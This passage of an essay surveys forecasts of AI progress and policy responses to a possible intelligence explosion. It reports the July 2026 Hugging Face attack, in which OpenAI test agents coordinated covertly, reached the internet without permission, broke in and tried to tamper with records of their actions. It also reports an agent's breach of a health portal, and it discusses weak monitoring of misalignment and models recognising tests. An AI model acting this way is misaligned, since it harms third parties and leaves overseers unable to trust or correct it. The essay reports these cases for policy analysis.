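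The interviews are more useful as a source of tests, because in 22 of the transcripts the participant discusses evidence that would change their mind. One company researcher was waiting for AI that could complete 40-hour tasks. A PhD student wanted to see an AI propose a new training method and show that it worked on a 30-billion-parameter model.

### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether argument could bring opposing forecasters closer together. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October, with 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting near-term events. They worked through 172 questions in four stages, competing in teams for cash prizes that rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

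The organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead to agreement, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the two groups didn't agree. According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and structured debate barely narrowed the gap.

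The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed even more. The worried side put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two sides worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

Thirty-eight of the tournament's questions have now come due. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four questions about AI:

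| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, those ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so together they are little more evidence than a single result.

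Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. On green technology, the experts again expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which this time made them less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts may simply be optimistic about the technologies they study, which would make their forecasts more accurate when progress is fast but less accurate when it is slow.

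The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term views to trust. It found almost no correlation between people's accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. More questions can be scored in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

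The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) now also runs a standing panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its first report, describes monthly surveys that track what the members believe and why. The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025. In October 2026 he scored his own forecasts and other people's against the previous 18 months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives these examples:

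| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
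| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

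The largest misses were in mathematics. In 2023, Grace and colleagues' respondents expected to wait 27 years for an AI that could solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median date for this was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, followed in November. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a bigger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

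Todd chose which forecasts to score, and other selections look less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey in which forecasters predicted scores on several benchmarks for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The median forecast was far too low only for a hacking test, where it was 62% and the result was 82%. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, there was less progress than forecasters had expected. Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic growth.

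Some of the misses also come from overconfidence. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. Before any of the answers were known, Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, could tell that many readers would be wrong. On one typical question, the ranges were so narrow that any result would fall outside at least half of them.

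The expert panel still does not expect AGI soon. According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), the panel's median date was 2050 in a survey that closed in May 2026. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, which required AI to outperform the top tenth of specialists at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs. The survey also came before the year's major results in mathematics.

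### Predictions that came too early

People were predicting human-level AI too soon long before these surveys. The field's founders promised it within a few decades, and *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that predictions tend to cluster around "25 years or so" no matter when people are asked. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 and Solomonoff's of 1991 to 2045 have not yet ended, but they are so wide that being right would not show much foresight.

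A 1960 model that Thorstad cites predicted that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, just weeks ago. The model had fitted the past well, but growth slowed in the decades after its publication, and on the predicted date there were a little over eight billion people.

Several recent public predictions have also failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent ones and lists five as settled. Of these, only the prediction that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal came true in time. The four misses were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by then, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The ledger selects the most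 attention-grabbing claims, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

Some of these predictions were wrong mainly about timing. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code at Amodei's company. Todd found that company leaders were a fairly good guide if you assumed that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18 months. Hinton's prediction about radiologists would still have been wrong with this correction, and applying it to every missed date would make it impossible to show that any prediction was wrong.

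In his annual report, the investor Nathan Benaich makes predictions for the following year and grades his previous ones. Of last year's ten, he counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. The last of his nine new predictions is "AGI 2027". Lee points out that the report doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear how Benaich will grade this prediction.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

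The most detailed dated forecast of an intelligence explosion is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence over the course of 2027. Because the scenario includes numbers for each stage, its authors can estimate how fast AI is actually progressing compared with the scenario. At 65% of the scenario's pace, for example, a development that it predicts will take 13 months would take 20.

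*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found roughly that pace in February. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. If that pace continued, the explosion would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%.

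Some of the scenario's political and security predictions did worse. In the scenario, by mid-2026 China had merged its AI projects and made computing power a priority, and the leading American company was secure against cybercrime syndicates and disgruntled staff. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that neither seems to have happened. The prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind was roughly right.

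In February, the scenario scored worst on how much AI speeds up AI research, the number that matters most for an intelligence explosion. An author explained on Second Thoughts that nobody can observe this number directly, so the grade is based on "an educated guess". The score was low mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's starting date.

In November the same measure seemed to jump ahead. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has sped up 1.9-fold and that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase, which implies that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now expect that by the end of 2027 a company will probably prefer AI researchers working alone to a team of the world's best human researchers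 without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, about two decades before the expert panel's median date for AGI.

This is a much better test of the intelligence explosion than another benchmark score, but it has weaknesses. METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure of 1.3, which would reduce AI's contribution to about 1.24. Even with its most aggressive author's settings, the group's own model had given a 1.7-fold speed-up by November less than a 4% chance, and its authors don't yet know what was wrong with it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April. It then moved to November 2027 in August. A date that moves by two years in less than a year is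 not yet precise, even though forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes.

The new forecast also assumes that companies don't deliberately slow down. If they do, and no such AI appears by 2028, the result won't count for or against the forecast.

### From benchmarks to runaway growth

The forecasting record is a good reason to distrust anyone who is confident that AI is decades away from doing a particular intellectual task. Any sceptical argument that depended on AI being unable to do original mathematics no longer holds. The record is much weaker evidence that AI will speed up its own development, because fast progress without such a feedback loop would also have beaten the forecasts.

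Suppose you give 10% credence to runaway growth. You think AI had a 90% chance of scoring above 90% on FrontierMath by now if runaway growth is coming, and an 80% chance if progress is merely fast. The likelihood ratio is 1.125, so the score should raise your credence only from 10% to about 11%. It should raise your credence much more if you had thought such a score very unlikely without runaway growth, but you would need a reason for thinking that.

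Benchmarks are also poorly suited to detecting an explosion, because scores can't rise above 100% and so may stop registering improvement just when it is fastest. Measurements of how much AI speeds up research and estimates of r are more direct evidence, though estimates of r still fall on both sides of 1.

Skill at ordinary forecasting may not carry over to these questions. AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, such as who will win an election. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how much worse these systems do on other kinds of questions, including what would happen if some condition were met. What superhuman AI researchers would do is a question of that kind, and nobody has a track record of forecasting it.

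Forecasts about the simulation hypothesis have no track record. The hypothesis implies no date by which we should learn the answer, and a forecaster who gave it a 30% probability could never find out whether that was too high. People can score related forecasts, such as Saad's prediction that our civilization will run thousands of large social simulations within a century. But even a perfect score would show only that the forecaster understood what our civilization would do. Finding many simulations inside our own world could count for or against our being in one.

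## Whether present policy should respond

Governments have to decide whether to prepare for an intelligence explosion while experts still disagree about how likely one is. People who want action now mostly argue that it will be too late to start preparing once an explosion comes, though they accept that one may never come. Their critics reply that some of the preparations would do harm if no explosion comes, and that governments have more certain problems to deal with.

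### Problems that better AI may not solve in time

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that preparing for superintelligence requires more than work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Many people who expect superintelligence disagree. They think that humanity will permanently lose control if alignment fails, and that aligned AI can otherwise solve our other problems, so nobody needs to work on those now. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid progress to bring "grand challenges", developments that force people to make important decisions that are hard to reverse. Their examples include new weapons of mass destruction, a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence, a race for resources in space, and the question of what rights digital minds should have.

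There are several arguments against leaving all the problems of advanced AI for future AI to solve. Some problems will arise early. For example, AI that can help design a biological weapon might arrive before AI that can organize a country's defence against one. Some opportunities will also close early. Countries may find it easier to agree on how to share resources in space before anyone knows who will reach them first. Preparation can also change how soon people get help from AI, since a government cannot delegate work to advanced AI if its rules keep that AI out of its offices.

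MacAskill and Moorhouse see urgency because they expect events to move fast. In their simple model, a century of technological progress fits into a decade if research effort grows about 1,000-fold. They then allow for laboratories and equipment that don't speed up. If these account for 30% of the input to research and stay fixed, making technology grow ten times as fast takes about 80 times as much intellectual effort instead of 22 times, so the requirement is about 3.7 times as large. They round this factor up to ten, which raises the required increase in research effort to 10,000-fold. They estimate that AI research effort would grow at least ten billion-fold in the ten years after AI matches human researchers, so they could have overestimated that growth by a factor of a million and still be right that a century of progress would fit into a decade.

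That margin is less safe than it looks, because the equation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lets extra thinking make up for any shortage of laboratories. If a drug trial has to run for five years, extra thinking can't produce its results in six months. But governments would struggle even with a much smaller acceleration. If a law takes three years to pass, lawmakers have to anticipate nine years of change at the present rate if technology moves three times as fast as today, and 30 years if it moves ten times as fast.

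### Visibility, steering and adaptation

The most prominent call for action came in September 2026 from 22 people, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence for an intelligence explosion mixed, and base their case on its potential effects.

Threats could grow faster than defences. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to make a vaccine and give it to each person. People could also lose control of the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 on a research task that would take a person a working day. If AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one company could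 do the work of about 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten. The few thousand people who now do this research at AI companies could not check that much work. Finally, the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another work only while none of them can vastly out-think the rest.

Chan and colleagues' first priority is for outsiders to be able to see how far companies have automated AI research. Companies use their newest systems internally before they sell them, so this automation could advance far before anyone outside noticed. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on how much research AI does, how quickly algorithms are improving, who oversees the systems and what has gone wrong. Governments could also require independent tests before a company uses a system internally, or place inspectors inside companies, as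 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants.

Steering means influencing the speed and direction of progress. Governments could let a company continue development only if it monitors its automated research properly, or limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period. They could work out how to pause particular AI research projects in data centres, and develop ways to verify international agreements. They could pay for safety research and work on neglected diseases, or run war games to reduce the risk that one country attacks another to stop its AI programme. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except one it favours.

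To adapt, governments would prepare emergency plans for mass job losses, international crises and loss of control. They would fund medical defences, learn to use AI safely in their own work, and set legal limits on how officials may use it. Because legal safeguards can take years to establish, Chan and colleagues want much of this work to start before anyone knows whether an intelligence explosion is coming.

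Many of these measures would be useful anyway. The table gives a rough judgement of six of them.

| Proposal | Use if no explosion comes | Main cost or danger |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reports on AI's share of research | Better forecasts of AI progress | Companies might have to reveal trade secrets |
| Reports of incidents involving internal AI | Fewer repeats of known failures | Staff time and bad publicity |
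| Medical defences against engineered diseases | Protection against natural epidemics too | Public money |
| Isolated networks for risky tests | Protection against today's AI agents | Slower, more expensive tests |
| Ways to pause AI work in data centres | Quicker response to a serious accident | Governments could abuse them |
| Limits on how fast capabilities may rise | Very little | Later medical cures and other benefits |

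Only the last proposal depends almost entirely on the explosion. Someone who thinks an explosion very unlikely can still support most of the others. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues similarly for "optionality", giving governments abilities that would help in a broad range of scenarios. LawAI assumes that within ten years AI could plausibly change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and that nobody knows what such AI would be able to do.

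### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of extinction by AI are too unreliable to guide policy. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a more general reason for doubting the scenario. They expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did, and people to remain in control of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero but research could settle the matter. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. This risk was speculative because the asteroid either was or wasn't on course to hit, and further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, since no measurement can tell us whether it will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the same class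 as the asteroid. Their definition implies that research into such a risk is worth funding, not that the risk is small.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this risk mainly because organizations test systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its makers would switch it off and redesign it. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is a problem for this argument because it happened during the kind of test that is supposed to catch bad behaviour before it matters. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents hacking tests to complete separately. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Stan reports that OpenAI later paused the training of its most capable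 models, which is the kind of response Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but tests can protect the public only if the systems cannot escape from them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's policy argument doesn't require certainty that they are right. They point out that protection against one possible future can make another worse. Keeping powerful AI in a few companies helps if superintelligence might escape control, because governments can watch those companies, but it makes the problem worse if the main danger is people using AI to exploit or attack others. They oppose "nonproliferation", their term for measures such as licences to build AI and bans on models that anyone can download. They think such measures are impossible to enforce for long and dangerous when they fail, because everyone would depend on a few models with the same weaknesses, much as computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because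 so many people used Microsoft Windows.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the ability to limit the damage from whatever happens. They recommend "no regret" policies that would help in any future, such as protecting the free press, funding research on AI risks, hiring technical experts into government, and requiring companies to be open about high-stakes systems. They also want early-warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. These proposals overlap heavily with the visibility measures that Chan and colleagues want. The two sides disagree about limits on development and about open models. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously encourage open models, though they admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control.

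The later essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) argues that a measure needs an especially strong justification if it responds to harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who would not be directly responsible for that harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. It compares AI with nuclear weapons, where control has been costly but partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, and the essay estimates that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. It also notes that the US government once restricted encryption software for fear that criminals would use it, and that encryption later became the basis of online banking.

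These objections apply better to restrictions on releasing AI than to rules about research inside companies. A delay of a few months may do little against hackers, but it could cover most of a fast intelligence explosion. A company that let AI run its research without proper oversight would be directly responsible for what its systems did, unlike a toolmaker whose customer commits a crime. Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that governments would keep asking for more power applies to both kinds of policy. They also admit that resilience needs many agencies to cooperate, which the US government is bad at.

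### If intelligence grows more slowly

Thorstad asks what would follow for policy if the singularity hypothesis deserves little credence. He discusses, for example, the windfall clause, under which AI companies promise to share profits above a very high level. He thinks that if AI is about to cause runaway growth, such clauses are among the most important policies and deserve enormous effort now. If progress will be slower, they are still worth having but less urgent.

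He also argues that people who fear an AI catastrophe without an intelligence explosion must show three extra things. They must explain how one AI system could come to dominate the world when its rivals and governments have had time to react. They must show that a less powerful AI could still destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, which is much harder than causing a financial crisis. And they must explain why anyone should act today, since safety work on today's systems may be useless for later ones, and future generations will be richer and better informed.

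His argument for postponement is much weaker than when he published it in 2024. AI companies are already automating their research with the kind of systems that safety researchers can study now. Even if this automation only makes progress steadily faster, without an explosion, the problems of the 2040s could arrive in the early 2030s. The other two demands are still valid and give good reason to doubt that slower progress would end in extinction. But they are a weaker case for doing nothing, because a financial crisis or a series of attacks by uncontrolled AI would be bad enough to justify incident reports and isolated tests.

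### Whose interests the warnings serve

Some critics distrust the warnings because of who is making them. An essay in Undark asks why the people who build and profit from AI are leading the calls to worry about extinction. It suggests one reason may be that pointing to a hypothetical threat is far easier for them than dealing with the harm their products already do.

The charge fits a general statement of concern better than the September proposals. At least five of the 22 people who signed the proposals have ties to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or Meta, though Stan notes that they wrote in a personal capacity. They asked for compulsory reports, outside auditors and possible limits on development, all of which would burden their companies. Anthropic has also warned that AI able to build its own successors might make it easier for people to lose control, which seems unlikely to help sell its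 products. Companies could still benefit, because a warning about superintelligence implies that their technology is extremely powerful, and strict rules can be easier for large companies to bear than for new competitors.

When somebody has a motive for making a claim, that is a reason to want evidence from people without that motive, though we can't judge from the motive whether the claim is true. The same caution applies when companies play a danger down, because they also have an interest in avoiding regulation.

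### Whether the warnings crowd out present harms

Some critics also say that talk of catastrophe takes attention away from people AI is already hurting. In a 2023 article for Scientific American, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender list wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination. Noema published a warning that fear of a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and researchers. *Big bang, low bar* disputes an editorial in Nature that made the same complaint.

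In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the charge with three online experiments. Between February and June 2024, they recruited 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons and randomly divided them into groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

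The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed. Its last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

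| What people judged about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after headlines on existential risk | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely they are | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely they are | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
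| How much they would matter | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How much they would matter | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the first change is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, and it goes against the charge of distraction. The one result that supports the charge, a fall of 0.42 points, narrowly misses significance and did not recur in the larger third study. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

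These results are good evidence that reading about an AI catastrophe doesn't make people stop caring about deepfakes. They are weaker evidence about governments, because a person can rate every danger highly, while a parliament has limited time and a research agency has a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open whether the warnings affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. The participants also answered immediately after reading five headlines, so their answers can't show what years of coverage would do.

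### How much evidence to wait for

The first *International AI Safety Report*, which a group of experts led by Bengio published in January 2025, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared when the harm comes, or it may be too late to prevent it.

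Scientists have disagreed about how to respond. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) that evidence should guide AI policy, and that policy should help to produce evidence, for example by protecting outside researchers who test AI systems. Stephen Casper and colleagues warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. They pointed out that the tobacco industry had delayed regulation by calling for more evidence. They proposed 15 goals for regulators, all meant to help people find and study the risks.

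In practice the two groups are close. Both want governments to make companies reveal more, and Bommasani's co-authors included both Narayanan and Dawn Song, who later signed the September proposals. They still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts something. This question is harder for an intelligence explosion than it was for tobacco, because people were already dying of lung cancer when governments hesitated, whereas the clearest evidence of an intelligence explosion would come only once it was happening.

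One compromise is to agree on a rule now and let a measurement trigger it later. A government might require outside supervision once AI can do a specified share of a company's research. People who think this will never happen lose little by agreeing, and people who expect it soon get their safeguard. But the rule depends on accurate measurement, and somebody has to decide when AI has crossed the line. Anthropic has its own threshold for automated research, which it revised between its February and August 2026 reports. METR found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold by 15 July, and published that view on 5 November, 113 days later. If the length of task that AI can complete kept doubling every 131 days, it grew by about 80% in that time. A useful trigger therefore has to be set well below the level of automation that anyone fears.

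### Making developers prove their case

Another response to missing evidence is to ask the developer for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models will not cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody intended. Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder misalignment. The company also lists weaknesses in its case, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

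Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined this case in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

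The result depends on who bears the burden of proof, because critics could not prove that the models are dangerous and Anthropic could not prove that its models would remain safe once they became more capable. An argument that depends on what models cannot do gets weaker with every improvement, and an intelligence explosion would improve them very quickly.

Nobody can enforce the burden through reviews like this one. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR had also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that automated research posed very little catastrophic risk, and the company's models have grown more capable since. For the assessments it published in November, METR got much more access and the right to say whether its findings depended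 on material that Anthropic had removed. This was an improvement, but Anthropic still decided what the public could see.

### What governments have said and required

Official attention to AI has mostly followed things that have already gone wrong. On 30 September 2026, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI agents, titled "Rogue AI", which dealt with attacks such as the one on Hugging Face. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, METR's president said that policymakers need reliable information about what people have observed AI doing.

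China has produced one of the most direct official warnings about an intelligence explosion. In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, said he had seen no stronger language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Such an essay can show what the leadership is willing to discuss, but it places no obligations on companies.

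The laws that do bind companies have gaps in their coverage of internal AI research, where an intelligence explosion would begin. Chan and colleagues reviewed the rules in California, New York and the European Union and concluded that the reporting requirements either do not properly cover AI that companies use for their own research or do not specify what companies should measure. A company could therefore automate most of its research without having to tell a government how far it had gone. By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete action from the US federal government, even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency and auditing.

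Rules on reporting accidents are also incomplete. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds important limits in the European law and argues that regulators will need to interpret it broadly if they want to hear about incidents like the Hugging Face attack. It also cites an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health portal in June 2026, which the government did not learn about until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. There may be much more to report. Olson (2026) writes in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models had done something an outside evaluator might consider a problem, though most had caused no known harm.

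No law, official hearing or government report on AI appears to rely on the simulation argument. The proposals by Chan and colleagues do not use it either. The policy debate comes closest when Narayanan and Kapoor mention people who think extinction would be immeasurably bad because it would prevent all future lives, "physical or simulated". That view is about the value of people who might exist in the future, and someone could hold it while being certain that we are not simulated.
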